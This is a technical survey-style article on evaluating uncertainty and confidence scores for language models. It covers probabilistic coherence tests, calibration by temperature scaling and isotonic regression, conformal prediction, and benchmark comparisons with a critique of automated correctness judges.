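A confidence score of 0.8 suggests an 80% chance that the answer is right. If that reading is correct, a user can weigh the chance against the possible gain and loss. Someone who gains $1 by acting on a right answer and loses $10 by acting on a wrong one should act only when the chance is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the score only ranks answers, they can't tell from it which answers exceed that threshold.

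### Credence and estimate

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, distinguish a model's confidence function from the numbers that people use to estimate it. The confidence function is a credence, or degree of belief. Imagine every way the world might be, and let Aₓ be the correct answer to prompt x in each of these worlds. The credence in an answer y, in any wording, is

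$$c(x, y) = P(A_x = y).$$

Matta and colleagues test whether the reported numbers could all come from a single probability distribution P. They don't assume that a model has a c, and nobody can read c from a model's weights.

A confidence estimator is a computable stand-in for the model's credence, c. Stated confidence matches c only if the model reports it accurately. A sampling estimator computes the share of k answers that mean y. As k grows, this share approaches g(x, y), the probability that the model generates y, so it approaches c only if g = c. Matta and colleagues call this condition sampling faithfulness and note that research on repeated answers usually assumes it without stating it.

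The condition cannot hold at every temperature. In the earlier example, the model chose "Canberra" with probability 0.60 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.1. A belief about Australia should not depend on a decoding setting, so at most one of these numbers can be the credence.

It is easier to check whether an answer's frequency across samples matches its accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For base models, which have had no instruction training, frequencies matched accuracy well when the models answered directly. When they reasoned step by step about math problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found that the share matched accuracy well for long reasoned answers. Frequencies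 can therefore serve as probabilities for some models and prompts, but each combination needs to be checked separately.

### Six conditions and a constant score

Matta and colleagues propose conditions that a confidence score should meet. The right-hand column applies them to a constant score of 0.7 for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Condition | Requirement | Constant score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
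| Normalization | confidences in all possible answers to a question add up to 1 | fails: two answers already total 1.4 |
| Product rule | confidence in a two-step answer equals confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the first | fails: 0.7 is not 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Entailment monotonicity | if being right on question A guarantees being right on question B, confidence on B is at least as high | passes |
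| Invariance | rewording the question or the answer changes nothing | passes |
| Calibration | confidence matches the share of right answers | passes |
| Discrimination | right answers score higher than wrong ones | fails: AUROC is 0.5 |

The constant score is calibrated only because it equals the model's overall accuracy, which depends on the mix of questions. If the model is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of history questions, and the test has equal numbers of each, the constant is 0.7. It has no calibration error overall, but it is 0.2 too low for geography and 0.2 too high for history.

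The case for normalization goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who treated credences as betting prices. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in Canberra and 0.8 in Sydney would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if the capital is Canberra, and $0.80 for one worth $1 if it is Sydney. They would spend $1.70 on tickets that pay at most $1 in total, so they would lose money whatever the answer is.

### Testing one reasoning model

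For their main experiment, Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, at temperature 0.5. A language model then grouped the answers by meaning. They used three question sets:

- 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, for normalization, calibration and discrimination.
- Two-step questions from MuSiQue, for the product rule and monotonicity.
- Pairs of rewordings from ParaRel, for invariance.

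The comparison covered stated confidence, a logit-based score (P(True) computed from token probabilities) and the share of sampled answers that agree. Calibration error is measured as a root mean square, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root.

| | Stated confidence | Logit-based | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from a total of 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
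| Average deviation from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The sampling share violated monotonicity on 31.0% of questions, while stated confidence did so on only 4.9%. Rewording a question changed the sampling share by 0.163 on average and stated confidence by 0.025.

Stated confidence did well on these tests because the model nearly always reported a number close to 1, and 1 × 1 = 1, so the product rule held automatically. These scores fail normalization, because six different answers with a confidence of 1 each add up to 6, a deviation of 5. The sampling share's zero deviation isn't evidence of coherence either, since shares of one sample always add up to 1.

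The product-rule figures need the same caution. A constant score α deviates from the rule by α − α², which is never more than 0.25, so every constant deviates less than the sampling share, at 0.257. The sampling share was clearly the most useful of the three scores, but its calibration error was 0.251, so its values were typically about 25 percentage points away from the observed accuracy and should not be read as probabilities without correction.

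### What the 31% measures

The question "Which river flows through the capital of Australia?" takes two steps to answer. The second step, with the correct first answer filled in, is "Which river flows through Canberra?" Matta and colleagues use the largest group's share of the 16 answers as the model's confidence. They count a violation when this confidence is higher for the full question than for its second step, which should be easier.

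Chance alone can produce such violations. The table gives the probability of a violation when the model's true shares obey the rule, assuming the same answer is always the most common.

| True share, full question | True share, second step | Chance of an apparent violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1% |

Noise could explain much of the 31% if many questions resemble the first two rows, but little of it if the model usually gives the same answer all 16 times. Taking the largest group also biases confidence upward, because a model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will have an average largest share of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This bias is greatest on hard questions, where the model's answers are more often split.

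Matta and colleagues argue that the violations come from the model and not from sampling noise. Their evidence is that using 16 answers instead of 4 reduced calibration error but increased the differences between rewordings. This check covers calibration and invariance but not monotonicity. A direct test would be to draw 16 new answers to both questions and count how many violations recur.

The monotonicity test also has a logical flaw. Suppose a model is asked which river flows through Australia's capital, and gives a credence of 0.9 to the capital being Sydney and 0.1 to Canberra. The model is certain that the Parramatta flows through Sydney, but is split evenly between the Molonglo and the Murrumbidgee for Canberra. Its confidence is 0.9 on the full question and 0.5 on the second step, which river flows through Canberra. The test counts this as a violation, but all these numbers come from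 a single probability distribution, so the model is coherent even though it is wrong about the capital.

The paper argues that whenever the model's answer to the full question is right, its answer to the second step must be right too. This is false in worlds where Sydney is the capital. The product-rule test has the same flaw, since it would require a confidence of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on the full question.

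Violation rates for other models ranged from 14% for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 40% for LLaMA-3-8B. Standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model. The experiment shows that shares from separate prompts are often inconsistent with each other, but it does not measure how often the model's beliefs are incoherent.

### The law of total probability

A sound two-step test must include every possible first answer. In the example, the probability of a river is the sum, over all candidate capitals, of the capital's probability times the river's probability given that capital. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this rule on seven recent models using their stated probabilities, so the method needs only text.

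Each item contains records from which the model has to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source is careful. Separate calls ask for the probability of a claim X, the probability of each state z, and the probability of X given each z. The residual is the gap, in log-odds, between the direct answer and the one put together from the parts:

$$r = \operatorname{logit} \hat P(X) - \operatorname{logit} \sum_z \hat P(z)\,\hat P(X \mid z), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

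Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to a source being careful, and assigns a claim from that source probability 0.9 of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Together, these imply that the claim is true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model gives 0.85 when asked directly, the residual is the difference in log-odds between 0.85 and 0.78, which is about 0.47.

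Potash also separated noise from incoherence, which Matta and colleagues did not do for monotonicity. He asked some items in three wordings. Residuals of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 average zero, which suggests noise, while residuals of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35 suggest incoherence that persists across wordings. To estimate the persistent incoherence, he squared each item's mean residual, averaged the squares, and subtracted a third of the noise variance, because that much remains after averaging three wordings.

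GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, but after the correction, the lasting part was 0.11 for GLM, which is compatible with zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help GLM more. The most coherent models were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, whose direct answers differed from the combined ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

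Within every model, larger residuals were correlated with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be near the truth. Even so, a user can compute the residual without knowing any correct answers. However, these items concern events described in the prompt, and a model that handles them coherently may still give poor estimates of whether the facts it recalls are correct.

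Other tests show that the same model can follow one consistency rule and break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But its probabilities moved in the wrong direction on 29% of comparisons that should follow a steady dose-response pattern.

High confidence does not guarantee coherence either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checks whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to 1. For a system called Jev, the average deviation from 1 fell from 0.142 on its least confident answers to 0.018 on its most confident ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, scored by token probabilities, the deviation stayed near 0.3 at every level of confidence.

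### Axioms for uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score U(x) need not be a probability, so researchers have proposed other rules for it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, give three, all about replacing one sampled answer:

- Minimal uncertainty: replacing an answer with a duplicate of the one that contributes least uncertainty must not raise the score.
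- Maximal uncertainty: replacing an answer with one unrelated to all the others must not lower the score.
- Consistency: if the new answer contributes more uncertainty than the old one alongside every subset of the others, the score must rise.

The stricter form of minimal uncertainty requires the score to fall unless the replaced answer was already the one contributing least. When one "Sydney" in the Australian example becomes another "Canberra", semantic entropy falls as required, but the eigenvalue sum of Lin and colleagues stays at 2 and so fails the test.

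Zhu and colleagues want a score that also reflects how different the answers are. Asked who wrote the "Queen of the Night" aria, a model might give Mozart 90% of the probability and Beethoven 10%. If the 10% went to Leonardo da Vinci instead, semantic entropy would still be 0.33, but their score would rise from 0.40 to 0.51, because Beethoven, also a composer, is more similar to Mozart than Leonardo is.

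Zhu and colleagues treat the answers as correlated Gaussian variables and give each answer a Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the joint entropy over all orders of adding the answers. The score is the sum of these values. Shapley values always add up to the total, so by the paper's own formulas the score equals the joint entropy, which they had rejected as too sensitive to near-duplicates.

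None of the three rules involves correct answers. Under all of them, five copies of "Sydney" should get the lowest score, whether or not that answer is correct. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes axioms that do involve correctness. They state how uncertainty should change when retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a retrieved document to the prompt, assuming that the document is accurate. The last column gives the average change for seven measures, with Llama 2 7B Chat on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

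| Effect of the document | Uncertainty should | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer stays the same, document supports it | fall | fell |
| 2. Answer stays the same, document contradicts it | rise | fell |
| 3. Answer changes from wrong to right | fall | fell |
| 4. Answer changes from right to wrong | rise | fell |
| 5. Answer stays the same, document is irrelevant | stay about the same | mixed |

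Every measure changed in the wrong direction on axioms 2 and 4, including three text-only measures (the eigenvalue sum, the degree measure and eccentricity). When the model kept its answer even though a document from a standard keyword search contradicted it, the average eigenvalue sum fell from 2.45 to 1.34. The text-only measures satisfied axiom 5 on PopQA but not on two other datasets.

The likely reason is that any document makes the answers more uniform. With Mistral 7B, adding an irrelevant document reduced the average eigenvalue sum over all PopQA questions from 4.18 to 1.08, which means that the answers to a question had close to a single meaning on average. A user who compares scores with and without retrieval could mistake this uniformity for knowledge.

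Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the assumption that a wrong answer always has higher uncertainty than a right one. They therefore restate perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers, which no practical measure achieves on every question. Axiom 2 is more informative because it identifies a specific limitation, that agreement among answers does not show whether the document supports them.

Soudani and colleagues therefore multiply the uncertainty by a factor that depends partly on how well the document supports the answer. When they used a fact-checking model to assess support, the eigenvalue sum's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA. The share of questions that satisfied axiom 2 also rose, but only from 7% to 25%.

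### Rescaling with labeled examples

A score that ranks answers well can be turned into a usable probability if questions with known answers are available. The usual tool is a monotone map, which changes the scores but never reverses their order. For example, a model might answer 500 labeled questions, with each score being how many of five sampled answers agree with the answer shown to the user.

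| Answers that agree | Questions | Right | Observed accuracy | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 of 5 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 3 of 5 | 100 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 4 of 5 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 of 5 | 150 | 126 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The observed accuracy is higher for two agreeing answers than for three, so isotonic regression pools the two groups and gives both a probability of 38% (76 right out of 200). It turns "all five agree" into 84%, but it can't improve the ranking, except through the ties that pooling creates.

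Temperature scaling is simpler and fits a single number τ, which has nothing to do with the temperature used for sampling:

$$C' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-C}{C}\right)^{1/\tau}}.$$

With τ = 3, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.61. A confidence of 0.5 never changes, and no value of τ can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly and its confidence is always above 0.5, this method cannot calibrate it.

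Mbacke and colleagues applied temperature scaling to stated confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after.

| | Natural Questions | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.322 → 0.016 | 0.021 → 0.008 | 0.069 → 0.023 | 0.325 → 0.183 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.330 → 0.015 | 0.041 → 0.005 | 0.085 → 0.081 | 0.113 → 0.111 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.304 → 0.129 | 0.034 → 0.008 | 0.106 → 0.027 | 0.056 → 0.056 |

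The left-hand numbers show why the map must be fitted again for each task and model. GPT-4.1's scores needed a large correction on Natural Questions and almost none on SciQ, so a map fitted on one would miscalibrate scores on the other. On SimpleQA, the initial error differed nearly sixfold between GPT-4.1 and its smallest version.

Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to tell whether its scores are calibrated. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares the calibration of token probabilities in eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. Calibration also needs to be refitted after a change in the sampling temperature or the number of answers, because either one changes the scores.

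### Prediction sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction uses labeled questions in a different way. Instead of attaching a probability to one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, review 106 studies that apply it to language models. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with text-only access. For an error rate α of 10% and n = 99 calibration questions, the steps are:

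1. Sample several answers to each calibration question.
2. Score how poorly the right answer fits the sample, for example as 1 minus the share of sampled answers that match it.
3. Sort the 99 scores. The threshold is the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new question, sample answers in the same way and return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

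Suppose the threshold is 0.7. In the Australian example, Canberra scores 0.4 and Sydney 0.6, so the set contains both. At a threshold of 0.5, it would contain only Canberra.

The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts it at or below the threshold. The argument assumes that the order of the questions carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability. It holds for any model and any score, although a poor score leads to larger sets.

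The guarantee holds on average over questions and possible calibration sets. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for 98% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, which averages to 90%. The true coverage rate also varies with the calibration set. With 99 calibration questions and no tied scores, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

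Ashby and colleagues compared 30 methods and found that, contrary to their expectations, those without access to token probabilities came closer to the target rate and returned smaller sets on average. This suggests that users who can see only text lose little by not having token probabilities. It doesn't show that text is better evidence, because the original studies used different tasks, models and error rates.

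Two common changes break the guarantee:

- The provider updates the model. The old scores describe answers that the new model might not give, so the user must query it again on all 99 questions.
- The questions change. A threshold from popular trivia can be far too low for obscure facts.

Ashby and colleagues describe a correction for cases where only the mix of questions changes. It gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and it requires an estimate of how the mix has changed. Another option is to calibrate each type of question separately, but this leaves fewer labeled examples for setting each threshold.

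### Answers that the model never gives

A set built from sampled answers can't contain an answer the model never gave. In the scheme above, such an answer gets the maximum score, 1. If the correct answer was never sampled for ten or more of the 99 calibration questions, the 90th smallest score is 1. The set would then have to contain every possible answer, not just every sampled one, to meet the coverage guarantee.

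Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how low this ceiling is. Three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters each gave fifty answers per question, with a coverage target of 90%. On SimpleQA, the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 37%, 34% and 21% of questions, the same shares for which the right answer appeared among the fifty at all. The corresponding figures on TriviaQA were 81%, 81% and 68%.

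A larger model helped only a little. Across all six datasets, the samples included the right answer for 61% of questions with Qwen3-8B and 66% with Qwen3-32B. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) state the same limit, so anyone who reports a coverage target should also report how often the calibration samples included the right answer.

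*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) restores the guarantee by adding a label, "everything else", which stands for all answers the model did not give. A set with this label always contains the right answer but is uninformative, so the method is designed to include the label as rarely as possible. It estimates the probability of unseen answers with the Good–Turing formula and queries the model more where another answer is likely to reduce this probability.

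The Good–Turing estimate measures how likely the model is to give a new answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers "Sydney" fifty times, the estimated probability of a new answer is 0, even if "Sydney" is wrong. In Azizi's comparison, the estimate detected missing right answers with an AUROC of only 0.55, while a detector that Azizi trained on labeled examples reached 0.78. With the trained detector, the sets and the extra label together covered 92% of questions, but 46% of questions received the label, and only 57% of those needed it.

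Azizi also predicts, from the question alone, whether sampling will produce the right answer. If a share ρ of the questions that pass this filter still have no right answer among their samples, coverage on the questions that pass is at least 1 − α − ρ and at most 1 − ρ. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, it is between 70% and 80%. In the experiments, average coverage was 74% on the questions that passed and 65% on all questions, so the filter raised coverage, but not to the target.

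A user who wants a single answer can control a different error rate. Ashby and colleagues describe conformal risk control, which limits an average loss. Let the loss be 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or declines to answer. The system answers only when the share of agreeing samples is at least λ, and the user picks the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given on the calibration questions} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

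With 99 questions and α = 0.1, this allows nine wrong answers. The chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is at most 10%, even if the right answer is often missing from the samples. This limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines, so if it answers only half of them, up to 20% of its answers can be wrong. If the model's samples all agree on a wrong answer for ten or more calibration questions, no value of λ up to 1 is strict enough, and the system has to decline every question.

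## Comparing measures fairly

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA in the paper that introduced it, but 0.58 on the same dataset in the paper that introduced Inverse-Entropy. The two papers used different language models and settings, so neither number is much use for comparing semantic entropy with a measure from a third paper. A fair comparison requires the same models, questions and settings for every measure.

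### Twenty-four methods on the same questions

In June 2026, Wang and Zhang published the broadest comparison of this kind for text-only access. They tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The open questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and the multiple-choice questions came from TruthfulQA. They used 500 questions from each dataset for evaluation and 50 for tuning.

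Methods based on repeated sampling used five answers at temperature 1, and a single entailment model compared them. GPT-5.1 judged open-ended answers against reference answers, and a program checked the chosen option in multiple-choice questions.

The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods. The averages cover twelve combinations of model and dataset for open questions, and four models for multiple choice. "Fixed" means the method scored an answer drawn separately at temperature 0.1, and "own" means the method chose the answer it scored.

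| Method | Open questions | Multiple choice | Answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTA | 0.698 | 0.502 | fixed |
| ArgLLMs | 0.721 | 0.772 | fixed |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.692 | fixed |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | – | fixed |
| Degree measure | 0.782 | – | fixed |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | – | fixed |
| PathWeight | 0.760 | 0.629 | own |
| Stated distribution, one pass | 0.771 | 0.795 | own |
| Collaborative Calibration | 0.787 | 0.734 | own |
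| DiNCo | 0.817 | – | own |
| Stated distribution, averaged over samples | 0.825 | 0.844 | own |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 | own |
| UF Calibration | – | 0.856 | own |
| T3 | – | 0.858 | own |

Five of these methods have not come up before:

- COTA uses the entailment model to check how many steps of one chain of reasoning reappear in others.
- PathWeight merges several chains of reasoning into a graph and favors the answer with the most support from shared steps.
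- ArgLLMs has the model write arguments for and against an answer and rate their strength. If the initial confidence is 0.8, the supporting argument has strength 0.3 and the opposing one 0.5, the final confidence is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.
- T3 ("think twice before trusting") has the model argue for each option in turn, then state probabilities with all the arguments in front of it.
- UF Calibration combines the entropy of the sampled answers with a test of how firmly the model sticks to an option when "all other options are wrong" replaces its text.

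On open questions, SteerConf and stated distributions averaged over samples gave the best results. The eleven methods that measure variation among sampled answers had similar averages, from 0.756 to 0.783. The multi-agent methods did not stand out. Wang and Zhang suggest that the arguments in ArgLLMs sometimes concern secondary points.

The ranking differed on multiple-choice questions. T3 and UF Calibration, both designed for a known set of options, ranked highest, while COTA was no better than chance. SteerConf did worse than a single stated distribution. Even on open questions, the best method depended on the model: SteerConf for the two Qwen models, the averaged stated distribution for DeepSeek-V3.2, and averaged top-K confidence for GPT-5-mini.

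### Different answers to the same questions

On open questions, every method that averaged above 0.80 selected its own answers, while every method that scored the fixed answers averaged below 0.79. The gap could come from better scores, different answers, or both.

A small example shows why AUROC can't separate these explanations. Suppose two methods give the same four questions confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The first method's answers are right, wrong, right and wrong, so its AUROC is 0.75. The second method has the same scores but picks a different answer to one question:

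- If it gets the second question right, only the answer with confidence 0.3 is wrong. AUROC rises to 1, and accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.
- If it gets the third question wrong, only the answer with confidence 0.9 is right. AUROC also rises to 1, but accuracy falls to 25%.

Something like the second case happened with T3 on DeepSeek-V3.2. T3's AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.703 for semantic entropy, but only 66% of its answers were right, compared with 78% of the fixed answers. Wang and Zhang suspect that showing the model arguments for every option interfered with its choice.

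On open questions, the differences in accuracy were mostly small. The averaged stated distribution was right on 70.5% of questions and the fixed answers on 69.6%. That makes a large distortion less likely, but two methods with the same accuracy can be right on different questions. Having every method also score the fixed answers would show whether the comparison is distorted.

Comparisons among the methods that scored the fixed answers are cleaner. BSDetector combines agreement with the model's self-assessment, but did no better than the degree measure or SelfCheckGPT, which use agreement alone. The degree measure also beat semantic entropy by 0.021. The two would tie if the entailment model gave perfect yes-or-no labels, so the lead must come from keeping the model's probabilities instead of sorting answers into hard groups.

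### How large a difference has to be

An AUROC from 500 questions is an estimate with considerable random error. If n₁ answers are right and n₀ are wrong, a standard approximation to the standard error of an AUROC A is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

An AUROC of 0.78 measured on 350 right answers and 150 wrong ones has a standard error of 0.021. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.82, which includes the open-question averages of most methods in the table.

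The standard error of AUROC grows when wrong answers are scarce. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, which leaves about 25 wrong answers. Its AUROC on CoQA has a standard error of about 0.04, and moving a single wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change the AUROC by that much.

Two features of the benchmark reduce the noise. Averaging over twelve combinations of model and dataset would bring the standard error below 0.01 if the combinations were independent, although they aren't quite, because the models answer questions from the same datasets. In addition, two measures that score the same answers share much of their luck. If their AUROCs have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

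$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

For two standard errors of 0.021, this is 0.030 if the measures are unrelated but only 0.013 if ρ = 0.8.

Wang and Zhang give no error bars, but their results for the twelve combinations allow a rough check. The standard errors below treat the combinations as independent.

| Comparison on open questions | Average difference | Standard error | Combinations in which the first did better |
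|---|---|---|---|
| Degree measure minus semantic entropy | 0.021 | 0.004 | 11 of 12 |
| SelfCheckGPT minus degree measure | 0.001 | 0.004 | 7 of 12 |
| Averaged stated distribution minus degree measure | 0.044 | 0.013 | 10 of 12 |

The degree measure has a small but consistent lead over semantic entropy and is effectively tied with SelfCheckGPT. The stated distribution has a larger lead, but nearly half of it comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, where it was ahead by 0.12. Without those two combinations, the average lead is 0.028.

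### The same number of samples, but different costs

Wang and Zhang rate each method's resource use only as low, medium or high, so their results don't show accuracy for a given number of queries. Semantic entropy needed six queries per question, five for the samples and one for the fixed answer. A stated distribution needed only one query and had a slightly higher AUROC. Collaborative Calibration used ten agents but scored lower than SteerConf, which uses five prompts per question.

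Giving every method five samples also favors some methods over others. Inverse-Entropy, for instance, originally used ten prompts with several answers to each, but here it had only five prompts. When Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples for a few methods on Qwen3-4B, AUROC generally rose with more samples for measures of agreement but only fluctuated for stated confidence. The lead of stated confidence at five samples might therefore shrink at twenty.

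### When the score and the judge share a bias

All these AUROCs depend on which answers the judge counts as right. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed the judges in 67 papers on uncertainty. Of these papers, 61 used an automated judge, but only 14 of those checked it against human judgments.

Judging errors do not always matter for ranking. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyze two cases. In the first, the judge's errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score once the true correctness of the answer is known. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result then simplifies to

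$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (a + b - 1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right).$$

If a and b are both 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.77 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.68. The estimate moves toward 0.5 by Santilli and colleagues' own formula, although they call it unbiased. The ranking of measures stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1, because every measure's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor.

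In the second case, the judge's errors are related to the score. If the judge tends to mark wrong answers as right when the measure is confident in them, the measured AUROC is too high. This bias differs between measures, so their ranking can change.

Answer length is the main example. Suppose that short right, long right, short wrong and long wrong answers are equally common, and that a judge marks every long answer wrong. Compare two confidence scores:

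| Score | True AUROC | AUROC according to this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for shorter answers, whether right or wrong | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Higher for right answers, whether short or long | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The judge makes a useless score look as good as a perfect one. More questions would not help, because the error is systematic.

ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, is often used to judge answers against a reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the F1 version of ROUGE-L gives "Canberra" a score of 1 but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" only 0.29. The longer answer therefore counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.3 but right at 0.1. Researchers have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

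Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures on four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each, using seven correctness functions to judge the answers. The ranking of the measures changed with the correctness function. Answer length by itself was a competitive uncertainty score when word overlap or embedding similarity decided correctness, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

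They also had four people judge each of 450 answers. The two functions that agreed best with these judgments were a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether texts are consistent. The recall version of ROUGE-L, which ignores the length of the answer, came next, but it gives a full score to "Canberra or Sydney".

The measures in that study need token probabilities or internal states, but text-only measures can have the same problem. On SQuAD, for example, longer answers were associated with more groups of meanings, which raises semantic entropy. If the judge also penalizes long answers, semantic entropy will look better than it is.

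Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, after checking its judgments against people's on the task being evaluated. They warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty measure, since its errors could affect both. Wang and Zhang used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead of word overlap, but they do not describe checking it against human judgments, and one of their target models, GPT-5-mini, comes from the same company. Showing the judge a reference answer reduces the risk that it shares the target's mistakes.

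Researchers can also favor a method through their choice of judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) chose correctness functions to improve the rankings of particular methods and measured how often each method then reached the top three. Its reference ranking averages over several versions of a language-model judge, which also reduces the effect of randomness in any one judge's verdicts.

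The analysis by Santilli and colleagues indicates that a judge's random mistakes mainly make differences between uncertainty measures harder to see, while mistakes related to the measures' scores can reverse their ranking. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Chen and colleagues, who conclude that an unreliable judge makes any evaluation of an uncertainty measure suspect.

### A second benchmark

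Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which works with graded quality and so needs no threshold for correctness. They reject answers starting with the most uncertain, plot the average quality of those that remain, and rescale the area under the curve so that random rejection scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1.

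They tested 18 text-only scores on GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Stable LM 2 12B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. The table shows each score's PRR averaged over the three models. They measured output quality with AlignScore on CoQA and TriviaQA, and with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue sum | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Degree measure | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
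| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Stated confidence, several candidates | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Verbal hedges | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

PRR and AUROC are on different scales, but the rankings can be compared. The two benchmarks agree on several points:

- The degree measure and the eigenvalue sum do slightly better than semantic entropy on open questions.
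- Verbal hedges do worse than numerical confidence.
- For multiple choice, stated numbers do better than semantic entropy.

The two studies seem to disagree about stated confidence on open questions. Vashurin and colleagues found it clearly worse than agreement and recommend it only for large models, while Wang and Zhang found it among the best measures. The results conflict much less when the procedures match. In Wang and Zhang's results, the single-pass versions of stated confidence also did worse than all the agreement measures, except for the full-distribution version. Their best results came from averaging over five samples, which also brings agreement into the score, and Vashurin and colleagues did not test that. The newer models may also be better at stating their confidence.

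Their translation results may contain another shared bias. On German-to-English translation with Stable LM, the degree measure had a PRR of 0.41 and the probability of the whole answer had 0.50 when answers were scored with COMET, a metric for translation quality. With AlignScore instead, the degree measure had the higher PRR, at 0.31 compared with 0.11. AlignScore's training includes entailment data, and the degree measure relies on an entailment model, so the two may make similar mistakes, though the experiment does not test this.

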